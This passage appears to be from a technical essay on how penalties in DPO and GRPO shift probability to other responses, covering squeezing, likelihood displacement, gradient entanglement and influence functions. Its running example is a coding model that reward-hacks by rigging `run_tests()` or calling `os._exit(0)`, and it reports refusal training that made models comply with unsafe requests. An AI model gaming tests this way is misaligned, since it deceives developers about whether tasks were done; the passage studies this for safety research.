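Class 42 has almost no probability to lose, so its result may seem odd. The formula shows where the top option's gain comes from. In the following calculation, honest solving is always three times as likely as exiting, and only the starting probability of overwriting varies.

| Starting probabilities (honest, overwrite, exit) | Change for honest | Change for exit |
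|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | +0.36 | −0.04 |
| 0.7425, 0.01, 0.2475 | +0.14 | −0.355 |

When overwriting is likely, penalizing it frees enough probability for both honest solving and exiting to gain. When overwriting has a probability of only 1%, the penalty can free very little, but it still lowers the overwrite's logit at almost full strength, because this effect is proportional to $1 - \pi_y$. It also raises the logit of honest solving by about 0.74 units and that of exiting by only 0.25. As a result, about 85% of the probability that honest solving gains comes from exiting, even though exiting was not penalized.

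This squeezing matters more for DPO than for GRPO, because DPO can penalize a fixed rejected response that the model would almost never produce, while GRPO penalizes only sampled responses. GRPO penalizes an overwrite with a probability of 1% about once in a hundred samples, so severe squeezing is also rare. But a long sampled response can still contain individual tokens that were unlikely.

### Several strong alternatives

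In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) prove that when a policy has several likely options and one is penalized, the probability it loses goes almost entirely to the others. They start from the same formula, multiplied by $\pi_a$ to give the change in probability, and leave out the factor $\lVert h \rVert^2$. They assume that $N$ dominant tokens, or modes, share nearly all the probability equally. A penalty of weight 1 on one mode then lowers its probability by about $\eta (N-1)/N^2$, while each of the other modes gains about $\eta / N^2$ and the rest of the vocabulary gains practically nothing. With four modes, the penalized one loses about $3\eta/16$ and the other three gain about $\eta/16$ each.

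RRV and colleagues consider this useful because the modes in their setting are different ways to begin solving a mathematics problem, and penalizing one that failed makes the others more likely. The proof also applies to loopholes, so if overwriting and exiting are both dominant modes, penalizing one makes the other more likely.

The assumption of equal modes is essential. Suppose three options have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and training penalizes the last. The squared probabilities sum to 0.46, so the log-probability of the 30% option changes by $0.30 + 0.10 - 0.46 = -0.06$ units. This option loses probability even though it is three times as likely as the penalized one. Only the 60% option gains.

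### Probing a language model during DPO

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in real language models during DPO training. They used four Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and two Qwen1.5 models (0.5 and 1.8 billion). They trained the models on sets of 5,000 preference pairs from two public datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. The models had not generated the responses in these pairs, so they probably assigned low probability to both responses in each pair.

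To see how training affected responses outside the training pairs, Ren and Sutherland selected 500 training prompts and assembled a set of probe responses for each. The set included the preferred and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, a preferred response to a different prompt, an unrelated English sentence, and strings of shuffled or random words. They then tracked the average log-probability of each type of response during training.

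The rejected response lost probability fastest. Its rephrasings fell considerably more slowly, and rephrasings of the preferred response fell more slowly still. The preferred response rose at first, then declined more slowly than its rephrasings. Researchers call such a decline likelihood displacement. The gap between the preferred and rejected responses, which is all that DPO optimizes, kept growing. The unrelated sentences and word strings also lost probability, much faster than they had during supervised fine-tuning with the same learning rate.

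Since every type of probe response was declining, Ren and Sutherland checked whether the probability had gone to the most likely tokens. At each position in the preferred response, they took the token with the highest probability, given the prompt and the preceding words of that response. They called these tokens the greedy response and added up their log-probabilities. Within eight epochs (passes through the training data), the total rose from −113 to −63. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred response from −130 to −90.

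Each token in the greedy response is the most likely continuation of the dataset's text, not of the greedy tokens before it. The resulting string need not be fluent or grammatical, as Ren notes, so it is not an answer the model would actually write. The top token at a position can also change during training. The rise from −113 to −63 therefore shows that the distribution at each position became more peaked, as squeezing predicts, but not that any particular answer became dominant. Ren found a similar rise when random words replaced the preferred response as the preceding text, so the effect was not limited to sensible contexts.

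Squeezing could easily be mistaken for generalization in these probes. If Ren and Sutherland had tracked only rephrasings of the rejected response, the decline would have looked like suppression spreading to similar responses. Unrelated sentences also declined, so the evidence that similarity matters comes from differences between the curves. For example, rephrasings of the rejected response declined faster than rephrasings of the preferred response.

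To test whether penalties on unlikely responses cause this shift in probability, Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were already likely when DPO began. Other responses then lost probability more slowly, and on Anthropic-HH the greedy response lost probability at the start of DPO instead of gaining it. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) had less success with this remedy in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. With Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.90, of rejected ones by 26.35 and of unrelated ones by 27.55, while that of the greedy tokens rose by 5.85. With the additional fine-tuning, preferred responses still lost 12.20 and unrelated ones 20.27.

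Mouiche and Bahi's method multiplies the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by a factor that shrinks as that response becomes less likely. With this factor, the gap between preferred and rejected responses grew by about 8.5 to 8.9 instead of 14.45. Preferred responses gained between 1.17 and 1.30, and unrelated ones lost only 1.42 to 3.86. This supports the explanation, but the factor also makes the reinforcement of the preferred response fade later, so the experiment changes two things at once.

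### When reinforcement cancels the squeeze

DPO reinforces one response while it penalizes another, and at some positions this removes the squeezing effect entirely. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses begin with different tokens, $y_w$ and $y_l$. Both tokens follow the same prompt and so share a hidden state. With equal weights, the two updates to the logits add up to

$$\eta \lVert h \rVert^2 \big[ (e_{y_w} - \pi) + (\pi - e_{y_l}) \big] = \eta \lVert h \rVert^2 \, (e_{y_w} - e_{y_l})$$

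The terms that depend on the existing probabilities cancel, and only the logits of the two trained tokens change. After the responses diverge, their hidden states differ, so the terms no longer fully cancel and squeezing can build up over the remaining positions.

Ren tested this in a model that had a 16-token vocabulary and predicted each token from the one before. Reinforcing random sequences made the predicted distributions flatter. Reinforcing some random sequences while penalizing an equal number of others of the same length made the distributions more peaked, even though the two kinds of update had equal weight.

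GRPO has a similar cancellation, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. In the earlier group of five honest solutions and three overwrites, assume that all eight responses have the same length. At the point where they diverge, the logit of solving honestly rises, the logit of overwriting falls by the same amount, and the logit of exiting doesn't change. The softmax then makes exiting rarer if honest solving was more likely than overwriting, and more common if honest solving was less likely, which is a simpler comparison than with a penalty alone.

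### Training with penalties only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that a model trained only with penalties can improve a great deal. This suggests that penalties don't mostly concentrate probability on bad answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, sampling eight responses per problem. They trained one version only by penalizing wrong answers and another only by rewarding correct ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each version solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with harder problems than MATH.

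| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Reinforcement only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training with penalties alone nearly matched GRPO on single attempts and preserved the model's ability to find a correct answer within 256 attempts, which reinforcement alone damaged. The differences on AIME are less certain because each of its 30 problems accounts for 3.3 percentage points.

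Zhu and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the logits. When training penalizes a sampled token $y$, the logit of token $v$ changes in proportion to

$$\begin{cases} -\pi_y (1 - \pi_y) & \text{if } v = y \\ \pi_y \, \pi_v & \text{if } v \neq y \end{cases}$$

This is the same pattern as before, with an extra factor of $\pi_y$ that comes from differentiating the token's probability rather than its logarithm. The factor is correct as an average over many samples, since the model samples $y$ with probability $\pi_y$. A single penalty in GRPO does not contain it, because GRPO divides by the token's probability when it was sampled.

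On this account, penalizing a wrong answer shifts its probability to whichever alternatives were already likely. In a model with extensive mathematical training, the most likely alternative is often the correct answer. The improvement therefore depends on what the model had already learned, and a coding model whose second most likely option is an early exit would not improve in this way.

A later paper, *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), found that training with penalties alone worked on only one of three models. On a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, success within 32 attempts stayed close to that of training with both rewards and penalties. Penalty-only training damaged the reasoning of a distilled DeepSeek model. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward fluctuated without steady progress, and the model eventually produced garbled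 text. Tang and colleagues attribute this to penalties that kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones, which is the opposite of squeezing.

Both outcomes are possible because the effect depends on which tokens are penalized. Tang and colleagues tested this by strengthening or weakening the penalties on the most likely or least likely 20% of tokens in wrong answers. As the single-choice formula predicts, stronger penalties on likely tokens increased entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, while stronger penalties on unlikely tokens reduced it.

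Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, tracked the probabilities of the highest-ranked tokens while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Under GRPO, the top token's probability rose steadily relative to the others. Training with reinforcement alone sped this up, while training with penalties alone slowed it but did not stop it. Peng and colleagues therefore propose stronger penalties only when the sampled token is the top one, because a penalty can then flatten the distribution.

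In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame squeezing for GRPO's failure to discover new solutions. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on up to 10,000 questions, the share of AIME 2025 problems it solved within 128 attempts did not rise steadily. This result is weak evidence for squeezing in particular, because GRPO also reinforces correct answers, and Zhu and colleagues' results show that reinforcement alone reduces variety.

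A sampled overwrite contains likely and unlikely tokens, so one penalty can have both effects. Most of the program may be ordinary code, where each penalized token was the most likely choice and its alternatives gain probability. The token that begins the rigged `run_tests()` may have been unlikely, at a position where the model usually continues with honest code. There, the penalty makes the honest continuation more likely and the other unlikely continuations, including a call to `os._exit(0)`, even less likely.

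## When a similar response falls and when it rises

The calculations for a single choice kept the hidden state fixed, so they left out the effect of similarity. When a penalty on overwriting also changes the hidden state, the early exit's similarity to overwriting lowers its probability, while redistribution of the probability that overwriting loses can raise it. The early exit becomes rarer or more common depending on which effect is larger.

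### Adding similarity to the formula

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the network by treating every hidden state $h$ as a set of free parameters. Gradient descent then adjusts $h$ and the unembedding vectors directly, and the analysis leaves out the layers that normally compute $h$.

The gradient of $\log \pi_a$ with respect to $h$ is $w_a - \bar w$, where $\bar w = \sum_u \pi_u w_u$ is again the average unembedding vector, weighted by probability. A penalty of weight 1 on option $y$ therefore moves $h$ by $-\eta (w_y - \bar w)$. Together with the redistribution term, the change for any other option $a$ is

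$$\Delta \log \pi_a \approx \eta \lVert h \rVert^2 \Big( \pi_a + \pi_y - \sum_u \pi_u^2 \Big) - \eta \, \langle w_a - \bar w, \; w_y - \bar w \rangle$$

The inner product at the end is the alignment of the two options. It is positive if their vectors differ from the average in similar directions. An unpenalized option loses probability if

$$\langle w_a - \bar w, \; w_y - \bar w \rangle \; > \; \lVert h \rVert^2 \Big( \pi_a + \pi_y - \sum_u \pi_u^2 \Big)$$

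For an option that squeezing already pushes down, the right side is negative, and the option falls even if its alignment is zero.

### Two similar hacks that move apart

In a hypothetical example, a model solves a task honestly with probability 20%, overwrites the tests with probability 60% and exits early with probability 20%. The unembedding vectors are $(-1, 0)$ for the honest solution, $(1, 0.2)$ for overwriting and $(1, -0.2)$ for exiting. The vectors for the two hacks point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, and the vector for the honest solution points the other way.

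The average vector is $(0.6, 0.08)$, so the alignment of the two hacks is

$$0.4 \times 0.4 + (-0.28) \times 0.12 \approx 0.126$$

The redistribution term is $0.36 \, \lVert h \rVert^2$, so exiting becomes rarer only if $\lVert h \rVert^2$ is below about 0.35. The alignment is small despite the high cosine similarity because overwriting is so likely that the average vector lies close to both hacks.

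The hidden state must also produce the probabilities, though, which limits how short it can be. The shortest one that gives 20%, 60% and 20% with these vectors is about $(0.27, 2.75)$. Its squared length is 7.6, far above the threshold, so the early exit gains probability. If all three unembedding vectors were three times as long, a hidden state one third as long would give the same probabilities. The alignment would then be nine times as large and the redistribution term one ninth as large, so the early exit would lose probability. The table gives the changes in log-probability in units of $\eta$.

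| Option | Vectors as given | Vectors three times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Solve honestly | +3.39 | +6.15 |
| Overwrite the tests | −2.00 | −1.77 |
| Exit early | +2.62 | −0.83 |

Both columns have the same starting probabilities and cosine similarities, so these alone do not determine whether penalizing one hack suppresses the other. The relative lengths of the hidden state and the unembedding vectors also matter. In this example, the exit's probability starts to fall when the unembedding vectors are about 2.2 times their original length.

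A real network differs from this model in ways that could change the outcome. In a network, a penalty changes the parameters of the lower layers, and those changes determine how far and in which direction the hidden state moves. The model treats hidden states as free, so moving $h$ after one text leaves the hidden states after all other texts unchanged. This rules out the kind of generalization that can occur when texts share the same layers. The formula also describes one step of plain gradient descent, not Adam or a long training run.

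### Loopholes that begin with the same tokens

A hack is a sequence of tokens, and a penalty on the sequence applies to each of them. Suppose the overwrite hack and the exit hack both begin by importing a module that an honest solution never needs, and then diverge. Because they share the import tokens and the text before them, a penalty on those tokens lowers the log-probability of both hacks by the same amount. Where they diverge, the penalty applies to the token that begins the overwrite, and the token that begins the exit may become more likely.

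Razin and colleagues note that additional terms in their analysis generally lower the probability of a response that shares its opening with the rejected response, and raise it for one that shares its opening with the preferred response.

The size of the effect depends on how common hacking already is. In the following calculation, the model chooses between the import and an honest opening. After the import, it overwrites 75% of the time and exits 25% of the time. The calculation covers only the output layer, assumes hidden states of equal length, and leaves out any effect of one position on the other. The changes are in units of $\eta \lVert h \rVert^2$.

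| Change in log-probability | Import has probability 20% | Import has probability 90% |
|---|---|---|
| At the import | −1.28 | −0.02 |
| At the point where the hacks part | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| Early exit as a whole | −0.905 | +0.355 |

In a model that rarely hacks, the import is an unlikely token, and the penalty on it outweighs what the exit gains later. In a model that hacks 90% of the time, the import is nearly certain and the penalty barely lowers its probability, so the exit becomes more likely overall. Penalizing overwriting early could therefore suppress both hacks, while applying the same penalty once the model hacks often could replace overwriting with the exit.

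The effect also depends on which tokens the penalty weights most. Ordinary DPO and GRPO weight every token of a rejected response equally, but some newer methods don't. *GAW-PO* (2026) computes weights from gradients. These weights tend to be larger near the point where the rejected response departs from the preferred behavior than on tokens that follow from the error. *Cliff* (2026) looks for the first mistake in a wrong answer, penalizes everything from there on, and can reinforce the valid part before it. If such a method placed the first mistake at the import, it would suppress both hacks. If it placed the mistake at the rigged `run_tests()` and reinforced everything before that, it would make the early exit more likely at both positions. These predictions follow from the calculation above, and neither paper tested them on loopholes.

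Rewarded responses can also cancel part of the penalty. According to *DaGRPO* (2025), when the same token follows the same text in a rewarded and a penalized response, the two gradients oppose each other, and they nearly cancel if the advantages, divided by response length, are similar in size. The function header is therefore fairly safe from suppression, because honest solutions share it with overwrites. The import lacks this protection unless the group also contains an early exit that the grader missed, whose reward offsets some of the penalty.

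Training on failures alone removes this protection. *TTPO* (2026), which uses GRPO only for its negative samples, compensates by penalizing only half of the tokens in each sample. It selects tokens that had a low probability at positions where the model was fairly certain what should come next.

### How a preference pair differs from a lone penalty

DPO combines each penalty with reinforcement of a preferred response, and this changes the direction in which the hidden state moves. Let $w_+$ and $w_-$ be the unembedding vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens at the point where the two responses diverge, and $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ their probabilities. A lone penalty moves the hidden state away from $w_-$ and toward the average $\bar w$. In a pair with equal weights the averages cancel, and the hidden state moves along $w_+ - w_-$. Leaving out DPO's weighting factor, any third token $a$ changes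 by

$$\Delta \log \pi_a \approx \eta \, \Big[ \langle w_a - \bar w, \; w_+ - w_- \rangle + \lVert h \rVert^2 (\pi_- - \pi_+) \Big]$$

In this expression, only $w_a$ varies with the choice of third token. Razin and colleagues prove that the ranking of the gains therefore depends only on how well each token's vector aligns with $w_+ - w_-$.

With the original vectors from the coding example, training the model to prefer the honest solution to the overwrite changes the log-probability of exiting by $\eta \, (0.40 \lVert h \rVert^2 - 0.744)$. The probability of exiting now falls if $\lVert h \rVert^2$ is below 1.86, compared with 0.35 for the penalty alone. Most of the difference comes from reinforcing the honest solution, which moves the hidden state away from both hacks. Adding a good example to the penalty makes the other loophole easier to suppress if the good example is unlike both hacks.

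In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one gradient step on a single preference pair raised the likelihood of the preferred response, lowered that of the rejected one, and left unrelated responses almost unchanged. It also raised the likelihood of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one, which the paper calls semantic spillover. The paper suggests spillover as a possible cause of likelihood displacement, since training on one pair can also raise or lower the likelihood of the preferred responses in other pairs.

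### Why preferring "No" to "Never" can raise "Yes"

Likelihood displacement remains a common problem in DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses toward zero, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats displacement as a critical issue for such methods. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

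The catastrophic kind can occur with a single prompt and one-token answers. Suppose a model answers No with probability 80%, Never with 5% and Yes with 15%, and the invented unembedding vectors are $(3, 3)$ for No, $(6, 0)$ for Never and $(-3, 0)$ for Yes. No and Never are fairly similar (their cosine similarity is 0.71), and Yes points away from both. The hidden state that produces these probabilities has a squared length of 0.66. The table shows the two halves of one update that trains the model to prefer No to Never, in units of $\eta$.

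| Token | Reinforcing No | Penalizing Never | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | +0.97 | −1.25 | −0.29 |
| Never | +1.25 | −20.85 | −19.60 |
| Yes | −5.57 | +13.62 | +8.06 |

The penalty on Never also lowers the probability of No, the answer the developer wanted, because No's vector is the most similar to Never's. This is expected from the tangent-kernel intuition. Reinforcing No has too little effect to make up for the drop, because No is already likely and its gradient is small. Yes gains the most because it is least similar to Never.

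For single-token answers, Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token is pushed down more strongly when $\langle w_+, w_- \rangle$ is larger and when the other likely tokens align more with $w_+ - w_-$. They also prove that the preferred token cannot lose probability in this setting if the hidden state is fixed, because its change is then proportional to $\lVert h \rVert^2 (1 - \pi_+ + \pi_-)$, which cannot be negative. They conclude that the squeezing effect does not fully explain displacement, because reinforcing the preferred token counteracts it. This objection is weaker for longer responses, where the reinforcement only partly cancels the squeezing effect.

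To test the theory, Razin and colleagues gave three small models statements about whether the ends justify the means and asked if they would say them. They fine-tuned each model for one pass over 1,000 such prompts with one-word answers. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, repeated this with up to ten different prompts, and kept only the runs in which the loss decreased at every step. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

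| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest drop | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, other spellings of yes and no |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of sure, Maybe, No, Never |

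The opposite answer gained probability when the two trained answers were similar in meaning, which fits the theory, but the gain did not last. In OLMo-1B, Yes had gained 0.40 on average after five steps. By step 25 it was no longer among the three tokens that had gained most in any run, and a lowercase "no" preceded by a space had gained 0.90. Most of the final displacement was therefore benign, because the model still answered no, in a different spelling. In Gemma-2B, the probability of No was 0.84 higher after 100 steps than at the start, so its reported drop was temporary.

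Razin and colleagues split $w_+ - w_-$ into a part along $w_+$ and a part perpendicular to it, which can favor tokens unrelated to the preferred one. A large perpendicular part allows probability to go to an opposite answer, but whether it does depends on which tokens lie in that direction. When No was preferred over Never, the parallel and perpendicular parts had lengths of 1.62 and 2.26 in OLMo-1B, and 0.16 and 3.14 in Gemma-2B. Gemma-2B had by far the larger perpendicular share, yet its displacement was mostly benign.

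Training on other prompts can add to the displacement. A pair lowers the probability of another prompt's preferred token if it rejects that token. Razin and colleagues show that a pair can also have this effect when it contains neither of the other prompt's two tokens. This happens if the hidden states of the two prompts overlap and the model, on the other prompt, already assigns a higher probability to the pair's preferred token than to its rejected one. Training on the pair then makes a third answer to the other prompt more likely and the answer the developer wanted less likely.

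### Refusal training that made models comply

Razin and colleagues found a more harmful case when they trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. They used 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and set aside 15% for testing. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a separate reward model chose between them.

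Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts the preferred and rejected responses were both refusals. After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. For example, Llama at first refused twice to write an email promoting a pyramid scheme. The reward model scored the refusal that began "I cannot write" higher than the one that began "I can't help you", and after training Llama wrote the email.

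A refusal that is slightly worse than another refusal plays the role of Never here. The penalty lowers both, and compliance, the opposite response, gains. For longer responses, the similarity of the hidden states contributes as well. Razin and colleagues prove that the change in the preferred response's log-probability includes the sum

$$- \sum_{k} \sum_{k'} \alpha_{k,k'} \, \langle h^+_k, h^-_{k'} \rangle$$

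where $h^+_k$ and $h^-_{k'}$ are the hidden states at position $k$ of the preferred response and position $k'$ of the rejected one. Each coefficient $\alpha_{k,k'}$ lies between −2 and 2 and depends on the model's predictions at the two positions. A second sum, over pairs of positions within the preferred response, has the opposite sign. Across the models and datasets they checked, more than 69% of the coefficients in these sums were positive on average, so overlap between the two responses usually pulls the preferred one down. They based a similarity score called CHES on this result.

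The remaining experiments support part of this explanation. When every pair contained one refusal and one compliant answer, with responses written by other models and labeled by people, the preferred responses became more likely and the refusal rates did not drop. Training on only the 5% of the original pairs with the least similar hidden states raised the refusal rates. Yet the preferred refusals still lost log-probability, by 27.7 in Llama and 45.7 in Gemma, compared with 48.1 and 59.2 on the full data. Their probability must have gone largely to other refusals, so a particular response becoming less likely does not show that the behavior it exemplifies has become less common.

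Razin and colleagues also trained the models only on pairs of two compliant answers, and the refusal rates dropped again, which is harder to explain. If the penalties had mainly suppressed responses similar to the rejected ones, compliance should have become rarer and refusals more common. Perhaps the probability moved to other compliant answers, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Similarity between whole categories, such as refusing and complying, is evidently too coarse to predict whether a similar response becomes more or less likely.

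The coding example could go wrong in the same way as No and Never. An overwrite may be a nearly complete honest solution followed by a rigged `run_tests()`, while an early exit may be a single line. The honest solution could then be the response closest to the overwrite in the model's hidden states. Training on a pair that prefers the honest solution to the overwrite might lower the probability of both, and some of the lost probability could go to the exit. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for how the probability of a third response changes, but they could not determine the typical signs of its coefficients, so the theory can't predict in general whether the exit becomes more or less likely.

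### Gradient entanglement

The same problem can be expressed without reference to hidden states or unembedding vectors. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses with respect to all parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that one DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

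$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C \, \big( \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle \big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C \, \big( \langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \lVert g_l \rVert^2 \big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that includes the learning rate and DPO's weighting factor. They call this mutual dependence gradient entanglement. The gap between the two responses never shrinks in this approximation, but the preferred response becomes more likely only if $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ is smaller than $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$, and the rejected one becomes less likely only if it is smaller than $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$.

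In the invented No and Never example, $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ is 0.97, $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$ is 20.85 and the inner product is 1.25. Both answers lose probability because the inner product is larger than $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ and smaller than $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$. If the preferred response had the longer gradient, both could gain instead, and a developer would see the gap between them widen while the unwanted response became more common. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often has the longer gradient. When they trained Mistral 7B with DPO on a summarization dataset, both responses tended to become less likely.

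They also worked out which tokens cause the entanglement. Suppose two responses differ in one token in the middle, and the model predicts the tokens after it more confidently in the preferred response. In a simplified model with freely adjustable logits, one DPO step raises the probability of the preferred token and leaves the probabilities of earlier tokens unchanged. It lowers the probabilities of later tokens, even though both responses contain them. These tokens appear in slightly different contexts in the two responses, so penalizing them in one also makes them less likely in the other.

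Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to classify the sentiment of short statements. When the answer was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative", the correct answer became more likely. When both answers continued with the word "sentiment", the correct one became less likely, and even less likely when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the identical words had a cosine similarity close to 1. The experiment supports the account of which tokens matter, but not the exact condition, because in both versions with a continuation the inner product was small enough that the correct answer should have become more likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the single-step approximation may be too loose.

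One remedy is to give the preferred response more weight. If $d_w$ and $d_l$ are the weights on the two responses and $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their gradients, assumed positive, the preferred response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise as long as

$$\rho \, \frac{\lVert g_l \rVert}{\lVert g_w \rVert} \; \leq \; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \; \leq \; \frac{1}{\rho} \, \frac{\lVert g_l \rVert}{\lVert g_w \rVert}$$

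*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this range the disentanglement band. The band narrows as the gradients become more similar. In the No and Never example, it runs from 1.3 to 16.7. DPO weights both responses equally, so it falls just below the band.

Chen and colleagues found that $\rho$ is typically positive during fine-tuning. Their method adjusts the weights during training to keep the ratio near the middle of the band, and it more often preserved the preferred response while suppressing the rejected one. On Mistral-7B, it raised DPO's average benchmark score from 24.3 to 36.4. Several other training methods scored about 36 without it, so it mainly corrected a DPO run that had performed very poorly.

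The band covers only the two responses in the pair. A third response $a$, with gradient $g_a$, changes in proportion to

$$d_w \, \langle g_a, g_w \rangle - d_l \, \langle g_a, g_l \rangle$$

In the example, Yes keeps becoming more likely until the weight on No is about 2.4 times the weight on Never. At ratios between 1.3 and 2.4, No becomes more likely and Never less likely, as intended, but Yes also becomes more likely. Similarly, a developer who tracks only the honest solution and the overwrite could see both move in the right direction while the early exit becomes more likely. The early exit becomes less likely only if its weighted gradient overlap with the overwrite is larger than its weighted overlap with the honest solution.

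## How well similarity predicts the spread

A developer who knew the gradient overlaps between behaviors could predict some of a penalty's side effects before applying it. Researchers already compute such overlaps for data attribution, which means finding out which training examples caused a behavior. They can check the results by retraining the model without some of the examples.

### Influence functions

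An influence function estimates how a model's behavior would change if one training example had more or less weight. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the technique from statistics to machine learning.

Start with a model whose parameters minimize the average loss over $n$ training examples. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. Now give the loss on one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The total gradient is no longer zero but $\epsilon \nabla L(z)$, so the parameters shift until the other examples balance the extra pull. How far they shift depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Solving for the new minimum gives approximately

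$$\Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon \, H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

and any other output $f$ of the model changes by

$$\Delta f \approx -\epsilon \, \nabla f^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ estimates the effect of removing the example altogether.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how the other training examples limit parameter changes. If moving in some direction would quickly raise the losses on those examples, the parameters barely move that way, so gradients that overlap in that direction add little to the predicted effect. Koh and Liang showed why this matters using a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of two images is never negative. Without the inverse Hessian, every 7 in the training set therefore appears to help the model recognize a given test image of a 7, but including it shows that many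 of them make the model worse at recognizing that image.

In a version with all ten digits, Koh and Liang removed training examples one at a time and retrained. For the 500 examples with the largest estimated influence on a test image, the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. Logistic regression suits the theory, which assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training reaches the minimum, but neither assumption holds for large neural networks.

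### Adding up the steps of a training run

TracIn, a method from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, doesn't need a minimum. It follows the training run and records how much the loss on a test example $z'$ falls each time the model trains on $z$. For small steps, the total is approximately

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t \,:\, z_t = z} \eta_t \, \langle \nabla L_t(z'), \nabla L_t(z) \rangle$$

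where the sum runs over the steps $t$ that use $z$. Examples with a positive score are proponents of the test prediction, and those with a negative score are opponents. To save computation, a practical version evaluates the gradients only at a few saved checkpoints.

By the chain rule, each inner product in the sum is the tangent kernel multiplied by the two loss derivatives. TracIn therefore adds up the one-step effects derived earlier, recomputing the kernel at every step. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) takes the limit of infinitely small steps, where the sum becomes an integral of the tangent kernel along the path of the parameters. This integral is the path kernel. Influence functions use only the gradients at the end of training, with the inverse Hessian between them. If the Hessian were the identity matrix, they would reduce to the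 tangent kernel of the final model.

### When the example is a penalty

Penalizing a response reverses the sign of its loss, so proponents become opponents. In reinforcement learning the advantage $A_t$ sets both the sign and the size, and the total effect of a sampled response $y$ on the log-probability of another response $y'$ is about

$$\sum_t \eta_t \, A_t \, \langle \nabla \log \pi_t(y' \mid x'), \nabla \log \pi_t(y \mid x) \rangle$$

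These gradients already include the softmax, so the estimate covers both the redistribution of probability and the effect of similarity.

With an inverse Hessian, a penalty can have the opposite effect from the one that the raw overlap suggests. Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of the log-probability of overwriting is $(2, 1)$, and that of exiting early is $(1, -1)$. The inner product is 1, so a single penalty on overwriting makes exiting rarer. Now suppose the other training examples hold the first parameter firmly in place and the second only loosely, so that $H$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the developer adds a penalty of small weight $\epsilon$ and retrains to the new minimum, the parameters move by $-\epsilon \, (0.5, 1)$. The log-probability of exiting then changes by

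$$-\epsilon \, (1 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 1) = +0.5 \, \epsilon$$

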